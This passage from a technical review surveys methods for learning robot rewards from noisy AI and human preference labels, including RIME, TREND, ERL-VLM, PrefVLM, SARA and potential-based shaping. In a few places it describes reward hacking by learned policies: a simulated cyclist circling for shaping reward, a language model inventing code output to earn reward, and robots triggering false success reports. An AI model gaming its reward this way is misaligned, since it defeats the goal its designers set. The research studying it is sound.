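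For the drawer task, Huang and colleagues also used labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, more than a third of which were wrong. Adding one demonstration to RL-VLM-F raised its success rate from about 20% to about 40%, while TREND reached about 90%. TREND normally uses two demonstrations for this task, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

TREND worked on the button and hammer tasks when 40% of the labels were flipped at random, but it performed poorly on both with AI labels that were wrong up to half the time, even though it had demonstrations. No filter can recover the right answers from labels that carry no information about them, and a fixed rule that keeps 60% of the pairs would still pass many wrong labels on to training.

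The 60% setting has the same problem as dropping a fixed share of labels. Huang and colleagues found that performance fell when the setting was too high or too low, and they recommend matching it to the share of labels that are correct. Estimating that share would require someone to check a sample of the labels.

### ERL-VLM: ratings and a bounded loss

Another approach is to ask the labeller a question it answers more reliably. In ERL-VLM, Luu and colleagues have Gemini 1.5 Pro grade one segment at a time. This avoids false differences between equally poor attempts but makes the reward model harder to fit.

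The program first adds up the reward model's outputs over a segment and rescales the total to a number R between 0 and 1. It then divides that range into one interval per grade, with boundaries b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on. The predicted probability of grade i is proportional to

exp(−(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁))

When R lies between a grade's two boundaries, the product in the exponent is negative, so that grade gets the highest probability. The program sets the boundaries separately for each batch so that the predicted number of segments in each grade matches the number the labeller assigned.

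Early in training, almost every segment is bad, so a batch may contain only one grade. Such a batch gives no information about where the boundaries between grades belong, and the reward model learns to predict "bad" for everything. Luu and colleagues therefore ensure that every batch contains examples of each grade, and they weight each grade according to how common it is. Comparisons rarely need this correction, since every pair has a better and a worse segment unless the two tie.

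Replacing cross-entropy with the mean absolute error limits the damage that one wrong grade can do. If the reward model assigns a probability of 1% to a grade, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability falls. The mean absolute error for the same grade is 1.98, close to its maximum of 2.

On the three Meta-World tasks from RL-VLM-F, changing the loss helped more than balancing the batches. Balancing mattered most for sweeping and opening the drawer. The robust loss had uneven effects in the RIME experiments, so the size of the gain here may depend on the ratings and the tasks.

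With the same number of queries, ERL-VLM matched RL-VLM-F on the drawer task and beat it on the other two. It also did better on all four groups of household tasks in ALFRED, a simulator where the robot picks up, puts down, cools and cleans objects. RL-VLM-F nearly failed there, but it had only 75 comparisons per task. Part of ERL-VLM's advantage therefore comes from getting more information from each query, not from handling label errors better.

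Luu and colleagues also tried ERL-VLM on a physical arm, using 50 recorded demonstrations per task:

| Trained on | Sweep bowl | Open drawer | Pick up banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the demonstrations | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Reward only for success | 57% | 37% | 30% |
| ERL-VLM | 73% | 60% | 47% |

These results show that AI ratings can be useful outside a simulator. The comparison does not include versions without the balanced batches or the robust loss, so it cannot show how much either contributed.

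### PrefVLM: sending doubtful pairs to people

RIME leaves out the labels between its two thresholds. PrefVLM, the method in *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), sends some of those pairs to a person instead. It gets its first labels from LIV, a model that measures how closely an image matches a sentence. PrefVLM adds up the similarity scores over each segment and compares the totals. It then sorts the labels with RIME's rules, keeping the plausible ones and flipping the very implausible ones. A person labels a random sample of the pairs in between, with at most one human label for every 20 pairs in the round.

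The human labels train both the reward model and two small layers on top of LIV, so that LIV's later labels become more accurate. These layers also learn to predict which action led from one image to the next. Without this prediction task, success rose at first but then declined, because the human labels described the robot's early behaviour, which had since changed.

On five Meta-World tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched or beat PEBBLE with 2,000. A version that chose pairs for human labelling at random from all recorded behaviour and did not filter the AI labels did worse than the full version, but still beat PEBBLE with the same number of human labels. Some of the reduction in human labels therefore comes from combining them with AI labels alone, without the filtering or selection.

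Ghosh and colleagues also reused the trained layers on related tasks, moving from closing a door to closing a drawer, and from closing a window to opening it. On the new task, 500 human labels were enough to match PEBBLE with 2,000. This comparison leaves out the labels used on the first task, so the saving matters mainly when teaching several similar tasks.

### SARA: rewards without the Bradley-Terry model

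Under the Bradley-Terry model, a flipped label does the most damage when one segment is clearly better than the other. SARA, a method from Rajaram and colleagues, avoids this by discarding the pairings. It puts all preferred segments in one set and all rejected ones in another, with tied segments in both.

One neural network turns each segment into a vector, and a second combines the vectors of a group into a single summary vector. During training, the program randomly splits the winners into two groups and the losers into two more. It adjusts the networks so that the two winner summaries become similar to each other and different from the loser summaries, then reshuffles the groups and repeats. After training, the reward at each step is the cosine similarity between the attempt so far and the summary of all the winners.

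The idea is that a bad segment with a winning label will look unlike most other winners, so the network gives it little weight. Plots of the learned vectors support this for recordings of a hopping robot, where many segments with winning labels but low reference rewards ended up far from the summary of the winners.

Rajaram and colleagues flipped some of the labels in existing collections of 100 to 500 comparisons. On one set of hopping recordings, SARA's average score was 85 with no added flips, 83 with 20% and 66 with 40%. A reward model that used the Bradley-Terry loss scored 74, 50 and 59 at the same rates. That model scored 86 with 10% flips, better than with none, which shows how much the results varied by chance.

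Across six sets of recordings and four flip rates, SARA beat this reward model in 16 of 24 cases, by an average of 5.5 points. The researchers report that the difference is statistically significant, but their test treats the 24 cases as independent. The cases come from only six sets of recordings, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests. SARA also did not always do best with good labels. On another set of hopping recordings without added flips, it scored 80, while a method that trains the policy without a reward model scored 108.

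Splitting up the pairs discards the record of which segments were compared with each other. A segment showing a half-open drawer joins the winners if it was preferred to one showing a shut drawer, while a segment showing a nearly open drawer joins the losers if one showing a fully open drawer was preferred to it. With many varied pairs, better segments still win more often, but with few pairs, a segment's set may depend on what it happened to be compared with. Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA only on fixed recordings, so nobody knows how well it would work in the PEBBLE loop, where the summary of good behaviour would have to change as the robot improved.

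### Distributional rewards and optimal transport

A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each situation instead of a single number. Contradictory labels can widen this range, which shows where the reward is uncertain. However, modelling differences between labellers can require many labels. Cheng and colleagues mention a method designed for diverse human preferences that needed about 100 times as many labels as their own experiments.

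*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter for chatbots that compares each label with the reward model's scores for similar answers. It uses optimal transport, which matches two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Here the difference is how far apart two answers are in meaning, plus the gap between the recorded score and the predicted one. The filter matches only a chosen share of the collection, say 60%, and leaves out the labels that are hardest to match.

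Pan and colleagues designed this filter for errors that depend on the content of an answer, a type of error many earlier methods ignore. It can catch a wrong label when similar answers have correct labels. But if a labeller makes the same mistake on all similar answers, the wrong labels agree with one another and the filter will keep them.

### When wrong labels are not surprising

All of these filters have the same problem because they treat a label as suspect when it disagrees with what the reward model has learned from the other labels. The robust loss makes a similar assumption. With the sigmoid loss, a label that the reward model gives a probability of 1% has a gradient of only about 0.01, so it has almost no effect on training.

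RIME's filtering works when errors are scattered, because no single wrong pattern can outweigh the right one. It fails when a labeller makes the same mistake often enough for the reward model to learn it. Suppose that when the gripper hides a shut drawer, the labeller mistakes the drawer for an open one in 80% of pairs. On those pairs, the reward model learns to predict the wrong answer with a probability of about 0.8, so a wrong label has a loss of 0.22 and a right one 1.61. With a threshold of 0.97, as in the walker experiment, RIME keeps the wrong labels and discards the right ones.

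All the labels that remain on these pairs favour the hidden drawer, so the next update further lowers the probability the reward model assigns to the correct answer. Once that probability falls below one in a thousand, RIME starts to flip the correct labels, which raises the error rate on these pairs from 80% to 100%.

If the labeller had made the mistake in only 20% of these pairs, the same steps would have removed the errors. Such a filter therefore strengthens the majority answer for each kind of pair.

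Using three reward models does not solve the problem either. The models start from different weights, so they make different random errors, but all three learn from the same labels. If most labels favour the hidden drawer, all three will probably learn to score it higher, and each will pass those labels to the next.

Correct labels can also look wrong because they show something new. Suppose the better arm in early clips is nearly always the one closer to the handle, so the reward model learns to reward closeness. In a later clip, the arm knocks the drawer open and bounces away, and the labeller correctly prefers this to an arm resting on the handle. This label has a high loss, even though training on it would help correct the reward model. RIME's moving threshold is meant to reduce the number of correct labels mistaken for wrong ones. On the two-legged walker with 30% of labels flipped,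 fixed thresholds led to returns between 98 and 468, compared with 741 for the moving threshold.

Ghosh and colleagues applied RIME's filtering rules to AI labels from LIV, without any human help, and found no significant improvement. Their explanation is that the reward model had already learned from unreliable labels, so filtering by its losses amplified the errors. They did not separate the effect of consistent errors from that of a high error rate, so the experiment does not isolate the hidden-drawer problem. It does show that a filter that works on randomly flipped labels may fail on AI labels.

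PrefVLM's human labels only partly solve this. People label only the pairs whose losses fall between the thresholds, but a wrong label that the reward model has learned thoroughly has a low loss, so people never see it. It can be corrected only indirectly, if human labels on other pairs improve LIV enough to change the labels it produces.

### What each method costs

The methods ask for different things in return for tolerating errors:

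| Method | What it needs | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| RIME | Two to four times as many labels at high error rates | Several thresholds to tune |
| TREND | One to three demonstrations | Someone has to be able to show the task |
| ERL-VLM | No human labels | The grades have to suit the task |
| PrefVLM | About 1,000 human labels per task | A person has to be available during training |
| SARA | A fixed set of recordings with labels | No tests with new labels during training |

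A scripted teacher can produce RIME's extra labels almost instantly, but an AI labeller takes longer. In the PLARE experiments, Gemini took about ten hours to label 10,000 pairs. At that speed, the 80,000 labels for the hammer task would take more than three days. The AI labels would also help less than experiments with random label flips suggest if the labeller kept repeating the same mistakes.

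For tasks that a person can demonstrate, TREND probably requires the least human work, because one to three demonstrations take less effort than hundreds of comparisons. But people can judge some behaviours that they cannot demonstrate, such as the backflip. The demonstrations also train the policy rather than the reward model, so they can keep the robot close to good behaviour while the reward remains wrong. This matters if someone later uses that reward to train another robot.

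PrefVLM takes more human time. In the backflip trial, a student gave 100 labels in about five minutes, not counting the waits while the robot trained. At that pace, 1,000 labels would take about 50 minutes per task. These human labels give the reward model information that does not come from the AI labeller, which is necessary when the AI labeller is usually wrong about some kind of pair. Spending a few of those minutes checking a random sample of the labels that the filter accepted would help catch errors the filter cannot detect.

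## When errors depend on what the robot is doing

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with labels that a program had flipped at random, but vision-language models get some kinds of pairs wrong far more often than others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) therefore repeated the tests in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, using errors that depend on what the segments contain. At the same error rate, RIME performed well with some kinds of error and learned nothing with others.

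### Choosing which labels to flip

A scripted teacher labelled every pair correctly, and a program then flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. Apart from uniform noise, it chose them by these rules:

| Noise | Which labels the program flips | Drawer example |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Those on pairs of similar segments | Two arms follow almost the same path |
| Magnitude | Those on pairs that differ greatly in the size of some feature, such as torque | One arm jerks and the other moves gently |
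| Margin | Those on pairs to which the current reward model gives almost equal returns | The reward model cannot yet tell pulling from hovering |
| Hybrid | Those with a high combined score for margin and one of the first two | The arms move alike and the reward model is unsure |
| Adversarial | Those where the wrong answer fits the current reward model best | The reward model already leans towards the hovering arm |

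Similarity noise comes in two versions. In "distance" noise, the probability of a flip is min(1, 1/d²), where d is the distance between the numbers recorded for the two segments. In "VAE" noise, a neural network called a variational autoencoder first compresses each segment, and the program measures the distance between the compressed versions.

For margin noise at 20%, the program ranks the pairs by how far apart their predicted returns are and flips the 20% with the smallest gaps. As the reward model changes, so do the pairs it is unsure about. The hybrids combine the two scores as

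score = α · feature score + (1 − α) · margin score

Li and colleagues set α to 0.5 for the hybrids that involve similarity. For the magnitude hybrid, they tried several values and kept what they call the optimum for each task and error rate. If that means the most harmful value, the magnitude hybrid's results represent a bad case rather than a typical one.

Generating adversarial noise requires knowing the correct labels, so it is a stress test and not a model of any real labeller. It targets RIME, which accepts labels that are plausible under its reward model.

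### The same error rate, very different returns

RIME was the main learner. The tasks were a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and the runner HalfCheetah, plus three Meta-World tasks: hammering, pressing a button and sweeping. Each result is an average over five training runs. These are some of the final returns:

| Noise | HalfCheetah, 40% flipped | Two-legged walker, 30% flipped | Press button, 40% flipped |
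|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 309 | 363 | 1,238 |
| Distance | 270 | 517 | 548 |
| Magnitude | 114 | 625 | 2,907 |
| Margin | 2 | 498 | 68 |
| Distance hybrid | 0.04 | 369 | 362 |
| Adversarial | 26 | 550 | 398 |

On HalfCheetah, the robot still learned something with 40% uniform noise but nothing with margin noise. The distance hybrid's collapse came mainly from its margin half, since distance noise alone left the return at 270.

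The two-legged walker often did better with structured noise than with uniform noise. At 20% noise, its return was 822 when the noise was adversarial and 633 when it was uniform, even though Li and colleagues had designed the adversarial noise to evade RIME's filter.

Structured noise led to a lower average return than uniform noise in 65 of 96 comparisons across the three walking and running tasks: 30 of 32 on HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 on the four-legged walker and only 11 of 32 on the two-legged one. On Meta-World, structured noise did worse in 47 of 60 comparisons.

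Many of these differences are small compared with the spread between runs. With 10% uniform noise, the four-legged walker's average return was 575 and the standard deviation was 270. On the sweeping task with 30% uniform noise, the standard deviation (2,078) was larger than the average (1,718). The collapse on HalfCheetah is much clearer, because the standard deviation was 102 with uniform noise and 5 with margin noise.

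Magnitude noise often did little harm. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because RIME can learn to recognise wrong labels when they all involve large torques. But on HalfCheetah at 40% noise, the return with magnitude noise was about a third of the return with uniform noise, so this can be only part of the explanation.

### Why margin noise does so much damage

Margin noise can matter even though it affects only close pairs, where errors are supposed to be fairly harmless. These pairs are close according to the reward model, which may be wrong. Early in training, the model might give an open drawer and a shut one nearly the same return. Flipping the label on that pair removes the information that would most help correct the model.

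Margin noise also makes all the labels on the least certain pairs wrong, so the reward model learns the reverse order for those pairs. With 20% uniform noise, each kind of pair still has about four right labels for every wrong one.

RIME's filter is unlikely to catch these labels. When the reward model gives each option in a pair a 50% probability, either label has a loss of about 0.69. That is below the thresholds RIME reached on the button and two-legged walker tasks in the original experiments, so the filter would keep a wrong label. Li and colleagues do not report which labels the filter kept, so nobody has checked this explanation directly.

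It might also explain the milder results on the two-legged walker. If the reward model quickly learns to rank the obvious pairs there, the only pairs it still predicts near 50–50 are those with nearly equal true returns, so flipping their labels does little harm.

### Learners without a filter

Li and colleagues also tested three learners that make no attempt to find wrong labels. One was PEBBLE. The second, RUNE, adds a bonus for visiting states on which its reward networks disagree. The third, SURF, adds extra labels produced by its own reward model. Their returns on HalfCheetah with 40% of labels flipped were:

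| Noise | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Margin | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Distance hybrid | 0.04 | 280 | 240 | 73 |

PEBBLE beat RIME on HalfCheetah at every error rate with margin and distance-hybrid noise, probably because RIME drops or flips correct labels once its reward model has learned a wrong pattern. PEBBLE keeps every label, so its reward model still learns from the correct ones. SURF often did worst overall, which Li and colleagues attribute to its reward model copying the teacher's errors into the extra labels.

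The comparison between RIME and PEBBLE is not perfectly even. Margin noise depends on each learner's own reward model, so the two received wrong labels on different pairs.

Li and colleagues conclude that methods without denoising can outperform RIME in most settings. They report that RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on the two-legged walker and 56% on the four-legged one. Their published average returns put these figures lower, at 81%, 50% and 28%. These figures compare RIME with the best of three rivals, a hard standard. Against PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher average return in 62 of 96 tests on the walking and running tasks and in 51 of 60 on Meta-World. Filtering therefore helped more often than it hurt, but it could fail completely where PEBBLE did not.

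Filtering is much easier when we know which pairs the labeller tends to get wrong. In another test on the two-legged walker, Li and colleagues added similarity noise and then left out the most similar pairs, whose labels were most likely to be wrong. This consistently beat plain RIME when they also knew the error rate. Even without knowing it, keeping only the half of the pairs least likely to be mislabelled still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%.

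Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tried to learn from the data which pairs were likely to be mislabelled. They trained chatbots on comparisons whose labels they had sometimes flipped, depending on features of the two answers such as their length. Their method corrects the Bradley-Terry model for flips in the same way as for uniform noise, but estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. On one dataset with 40% of labels flipped, standard training ranked 59% of clean test pairs correctly, and their method 99%. The test favoured the method, because the estimated flip rate had the same mathematical form as the rule that produced the flips and used some of the same features. With an AI labeller, someone would first have to guess which features matter. Pan and colleagues still describe learning reward models from errors of this kind as an open problem.

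### Labels from a vision-language model

Li and colleagues then replaced the artificial errors with real ones. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, labelled images from CartPole and from the Meta-World soccer task, using a prompt like the one in RL-VLM-F. For comparison, the researchers flipped the same share of correct labels at random:

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Labels wrong | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform noise |
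|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model's labels on CartPole were barely better than chance on average, yet training on them produced a fairly good policy, while training with uniform noise at the same error rate failed completely. Li and colleagues explain that most of the wrong labels were on pairs of nearly identical images. In one example, the pole leans left in one image and right in the other, at almost the same angle.

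For example, suppose 90% of the pairs are nearly identical and the labeller guesses on them, but it gets only 8% of the remaining, clear pairs wrong. Its overall error rate is 45.8%, yet the fitted gap in reward on the clear pairs can still reach 2.4. If labels instead flipped at random at that rate across all pairs, no fitted gap could exceed 0.17.

Li and colleagues illustrate their explanation with example images but do not give error rates for similar and dissimilar pairs. Two other results make the explanation plausible. Wang and colleagues found that labels became more accurate as the difference in progress grew. When Luu and colleagues trained RL-VLM-F with a mean absolute error loss, which protects against uniform noise, performance improved only slightly. They suspect that ambiguous pairs were a bigger problem than wrong labels.

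With the larger models, the opposite happened in CartPole: uniform noise led to better returns at both error rates, 7.0% and 0.8%. If that difference is real, the few errors these models made were more harmful than random ones. But Li and colleagues trained only one policy for each of the larger models, so the difference could be chance. Single runs can be unreliable, as the soccer results show. With uniform noise, the return was 362 when 35.6% of labels were wrong and 3 when 29.6% were wrong, although fewer errors should help.

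The robot did not learn the soccer task from any set of labels. Only some of the labeling errors there involved similar images. In one image, the ball was already in the goal, but the labeling model described it as out of view. If the labeling model repeats this error whenever the goal frame partly covers the ball, the reward model will learn to undervalue scoring.

### Which errors matter

Research on image classification supports the idea that errors on clear cases do the most harm. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to sort artificial data points into ten classes. Errors spread evenly across the points did little harm until most labels were wrong. Flipping the labels of the points furthest from any class boundary lowered accuracy substantially at error rates of only 10% and 20%. Two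 methods for handling wrong labels helped at 10%. At higher rates, one had little effect and the other, co-teaching, made things worse. In co-teaching, two networks choose training examples for each other, much as TREND's three reward models do. On real photographs, the difference between structured and less structured noise was usually much smaller.

For robots, a clear case is a pair that differs greatly in reward, but not necessarily in appearance. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) point out in *DAPPER* that people can easily see that two attempts differ and still not know which is better, for instance when both are bad in different ways. Conversely, two images of a drawer may look almost identical but differ greatly in reward because the gripper holds the handle in only one of them. This mismatch may be why distance noise, which Li and colleagues expected to be mild, was harmful on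 the hammer task. At 10%, it led to a return of 1,378, compared with 4,058 for uniform noise.

People also make consistent "errors" that depend on what the robot does. In a study with five volunteers, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most people preferred the segment with the lower reference return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They did so even though the screen showed both returns as a guide for hard cases. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people compared the movements of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, and their labels contradicted the reference reward on 60% of pairs in one collection and 55% in another. The paper treats this as noise and imitates it on another task by flipping labels at random. But guessing would give an error rate of about 50%, so unless the excess is chance, people must have been judging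 by something that the reference reward penalises. Random flips cannot reproduce that.

Systematic label errors do harm when they favour one kind of behaviour over another, whereas equal leniency towards every answer cancels out. In experiments with language models, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that systematic errors in how raters used a scale hardly affected the reward model, but replacing labels with random ones did affect it.

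When a particular behaviour triggers label errors, the damage depends on whether the robot can learn to produce that behaviour. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models that learned to add decimal numbers. A program rewarded correct answers, and the researchers added errors to it. Random errors only slowed learning. When the program also rewarded any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", performance fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write code and invent the code's output. In another comparison, errors lopsided around the correct answer led to collapse, while symmetric errors led only to a plateau, despite a higher overall error rate.

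*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a wrongly rewarded behaviour exploitable if the policy can produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues prove a similar result in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) for a simplified policy that makes a single choice. A wrong reward for an option has almost no effect if the policy is very unlikely to choose that option at the start. Some errors can also help. A policy that often reaches a mediocre outcome, such as hovering by the handle, can get stuck there, and a wrongly low reward for hovering can push it towards pulling. The result about unlikely options offers limited reassurance, because a robot that explores for long enough may still find a behaviour that was improbable at first.

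### What to report beside the error rate

A single error rate averages over all of these differences. Three further measurements would make it much more informative.

Researchers can group the pairs by what they show, such as whether the handle is visible or hidden, and report an error rate for each group. A labeller with a 5% error rate overall can still be wrong on every pair in which the drawer is hidden, which was enough to mislead the robot in the earlier example.

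Within each group, the effect on the reward depends on whether the wrong labels favour the same behaviour, and even a small shared tendency has an effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a shift from 50% to 53% in how often raters prefer one kind of answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this shift adds 0.12 to the fitted reward difference, and collecting more labels from the same raters would not remove it.

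Labellers with the same error rate can differ in how much reward separates the pairs they mislabel. Suppose two labellers each get ten labels wrong, the first on pairs whose drawer positions differ by one millimetre and the second on pairs whose positions differ by ten centimetres. The second labeller's mistakes are a hundred times as large. Averaging the gap in reference reward over the mislabelled pairs would show this. That average requires a reference reward, so on a physical robot someone would have to measure the drawer or judge the size of the difference.

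The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs cannot replace these measurements. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping labels shrank the gaps between a language reward model's scores, while its accuracy changed much less. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap for the smaller of two models. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These measures usually predicted the trained chatbot's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

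## Using AI labels so that errors do less harm

RL-VLM-F rewards the robot based only on AI labels, so any behaviour the labels overrate becomes part of the robot's goal. On many tasks, a simulator or sensor can detect whether the robot has succeeded. This signal is usually too rare to learn from alone, but it can define the goal while the AI labels only guide the search. Wrong labels then slow training but don't change which behaviour is best.

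### Rewards that cancel out

Adding guidance to a task's reward is called *reward shaping*, and it can backfire. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned extra reward for progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

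Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains reward by moving to a more promising state and loses it again by moving back. With discounting, the added reward at step k counts as γᵏ⁺¹Φ(sₖ₊₁) − γᵏΦ(sₖ). The potential of each state along the way therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. As the derivation in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, only the two ends of a T-step attempt remain:

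total added reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The robot does not choose its starting state s₀, and designers set the potential of the final state to zero. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking however wrong the potential is. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can change which policy is best in some environments.

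Suppose a labeller overrates hovering. The learned potential is 0.2 at the start, 0.8 for hovering above the handle, 0.1 for gripping it, 0.3 for a half-open drawer and 0.9 for an open one. Attempts last three steps, γ is 0.9, and the potential counts as zero at the end:

| Step | Arm that opens the drawer | Added reward | Arm that hovers | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grips the handle | 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.11 | Moves above the handle | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52 |
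| 2 | Pulls the drawer half open | 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.17 | Stays there | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08 |
| 3 | Opens the drawer fully | 0 − 0.3 = −0.30 | Stays there | 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 |

After discounting, the added rewards total −0.20 for both arms. The arm that opens the drawer also earns a success reward of 1 on the third step, discounted to 0.81, so its total is still 0.81 higher. If the robot instead received the learned numbers directly as rewards, on top of the success reward, hovering would earn 2.17 and opening the drawer 1.91.

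The wrong potential still does some harm. On the first step, hovering earns 0.52 and gripping loses 0.11, so an inexperienced robot is drawn to hovering first. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting with Q-values that already include the potential. A Q-value is the robot's estimate of the return from taking an action in a given state, so a wrong potential acts as a wrong initial estimate, which experience can correct. The proof covers learners that store a separate value for each state and action, so it does not automatically extend to neural networks.

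### VLM-PBRS: labels as a potential

Müller and Kudenko applied this idea to AI labels in VLM-PBRS (PBRS stands for potential-based reward shaping). It fits a network to image comparisons, much as RL-VLM-F does, but uses the network's output as a potential. The robot also receives a reward of 1 for every step the object is at its goal.

The method keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9, so the step that first reaches the goal always earns at least 0.1. This choice follows the same two researchers' earlier paper. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that the benefit of shaping depends on the size of the task reward and on the initial Q-values. Adding a constant to every potential can speed up learning even though it doesn't change the order of the potentials.

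The labellers, Ovis2 and Qwen3-VL, were both small enough to run on a single graphics card. They supplied 20 labels every 4,000 training steps, or about 5,000 labels over a million steps. Using 10 or 40 labels per round instead made little difference, but 5 was too few.

Müller and Kudenko compared VLM-PBRS with the success signal alone, with a hand-written reward, and with a version of RL-VLM-F that also received the success signal. The two label-based methods used the same labellers and prompts, so the main difference was whether the learned number was used as a potential or as a reward. They measured each method's discounted return under the success signal, averaged over five runs.

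With the success signal alone, the robot learned quickly in runs where it happened to reach the goal, but in many runs it never did. VLM-PBRS learned faster on all five tasks in the main comparison. In Meta-World, its runs approached the best possible return within 200,000 steps, and on the button task it beat the hand-written reward. It learned more slowly and less reliably in the kitchen tasks. Using the learned number directly as a reward worked about as well as VLM-PBRS for the window and the microwave, but interfered with learning to press the button, turn on the burner and switch on the light.

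For opening a drawer and opening a door, the labels were no more accurate than always choosing the second image. Training with VLM-PBRS still worked slightly better than training with the success signal alone, though much worse than training with the hand-written reward. Labels for the window task were only a few percentage points more accurate, yet the robot learned that task quickly. Order bias probably explains the difference, because it had hidden mostly correct judgements about the window but mostly wrong ones about the drawer.

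### What happens when every label is wrong

Müller and Kudenko controlled label quality on the door task by replacing the vision-language model with a program that gave a fixed share of correct labels. They trained 20 policies at each accuracy level. More accurate labels generally led to faster learning, with clear gains from 60% accuracy upwards.

When label accuracy was below 50%, the potential steered the robot away from opening the door, and early in training the robot tended to do worse than with the success signal alone. But it eventually learned the task even when every label was wrong. This is a stronger test than randomly flipping labels, because the errors all favour the same wrong behaviour, and a robot maximising a reward learned from those labels would keep the door shut.

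Even with entirely wrong labels, the robot ended up doing better than with no labels. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any potential may make exploration more efficient, even one that points away from the goal. This result comes from one task, and they warn that wrong labels could make learning slower than with the original reward. If a robot has to pass through a state that the potential penalises heavily, it may not reach the goal within a realistic training time.

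### The price of the guarantee

VLM-PBRS needs a correct success signal, whereas RL-VLM-F was designed for tasks that have none. A simulator provides the signal automatically, but on a physical robot someone has to install a sensor or check each attempt. If a vision-language model judged success instead, its errors would again change the learned objective. Shaping preserves the best policy under the task reward, so if the model reported success too early, the best policy would be to trigger those false reports.

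The guarantee also doesn't cover how quickly the robot learns. Training eventually stops, and a robot that has not found the goal by then has learned nothing useful, even if the best policy is unchanged in theory.

Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the potential can safely change during training if each step uses the potential from when the robot left one state and the potential from when it reached the next. VLM-PBRS instead recalculates the added reward for every stored step using the newest potential. At any given moment this is ordinary shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Over time, however, the robot faces a series of slightly different learning problems, and the proof does not cover how well a neural network learns under those changes. Bahrpeyma therefore lists the method's guarantee as claimed but unverified. Müller and Kudenko themselves note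 that frequent changes to the rewards may slow learning.

### Ignoring weak scores

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) also kept the success signal but added a similarity reward based on CLIP. They noticed that irrelevant actions often earned small positive scores, because CLIP rates almost any picture of a robot arm as slightly similar to a sentence about one. A robot can collect these scores at every step without making progress.

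MARVL uses the first 10,000 steps to measure this background level. It sets a threshold θ at a chosen quantile of the scores from those steps, and then replaces each raw score r with

1 / (1 + exp(−κ(r − θ)))

where κ controls how sharply the reward rises around the threshold. For example, if θ is 0.25 and κ is 100, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.007 and a score of 0.30 becomes 0.993. A robot that idles at 0.20 for 500 steps would collect 100 in raw scores but only about 3 after this correction.

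Without the threshold, the robot took longer to learn to open a door, and its performance at pressing a button collapsed during training. MARVL with the threshold matched or beat Meta-World's hand-written rewards on several of eight tasks. The threshold was only partly responsible, because Zhou and colleagues had also fine-tuned CLIP on 500 simulated images and split each task into stages with their own target pictures.

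A threshold suppresses weak false matches but amplifies strong ones. If an image in which the gripper hides the drawer scores 0.30, the robot now earns almost the maximum reward for staying there. The threshold is also based only on behaviour from the first 10,000 steps, so it may be too low for misleading scenes that the robot discovers later. Potential-based shaping instead penalises idling. With γ at 0.99, the robot loses 0.002 reward per step by staying in a state with a potential of 0.20, and it loses more at higher potentials.

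### When one wrong label spoils the attempt

Some tasks depend on what the robot has already done. If it has to fetch coffee and then take it to an office, its position in the office does not show whether it has the coffee. A *reward machine* keeps track of this. It is a small diagram of stages, such as "no coffee yet", "has coffee" and "delivered" (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*). Events move the robot from one stage to the next, and these moves can earn rewards.

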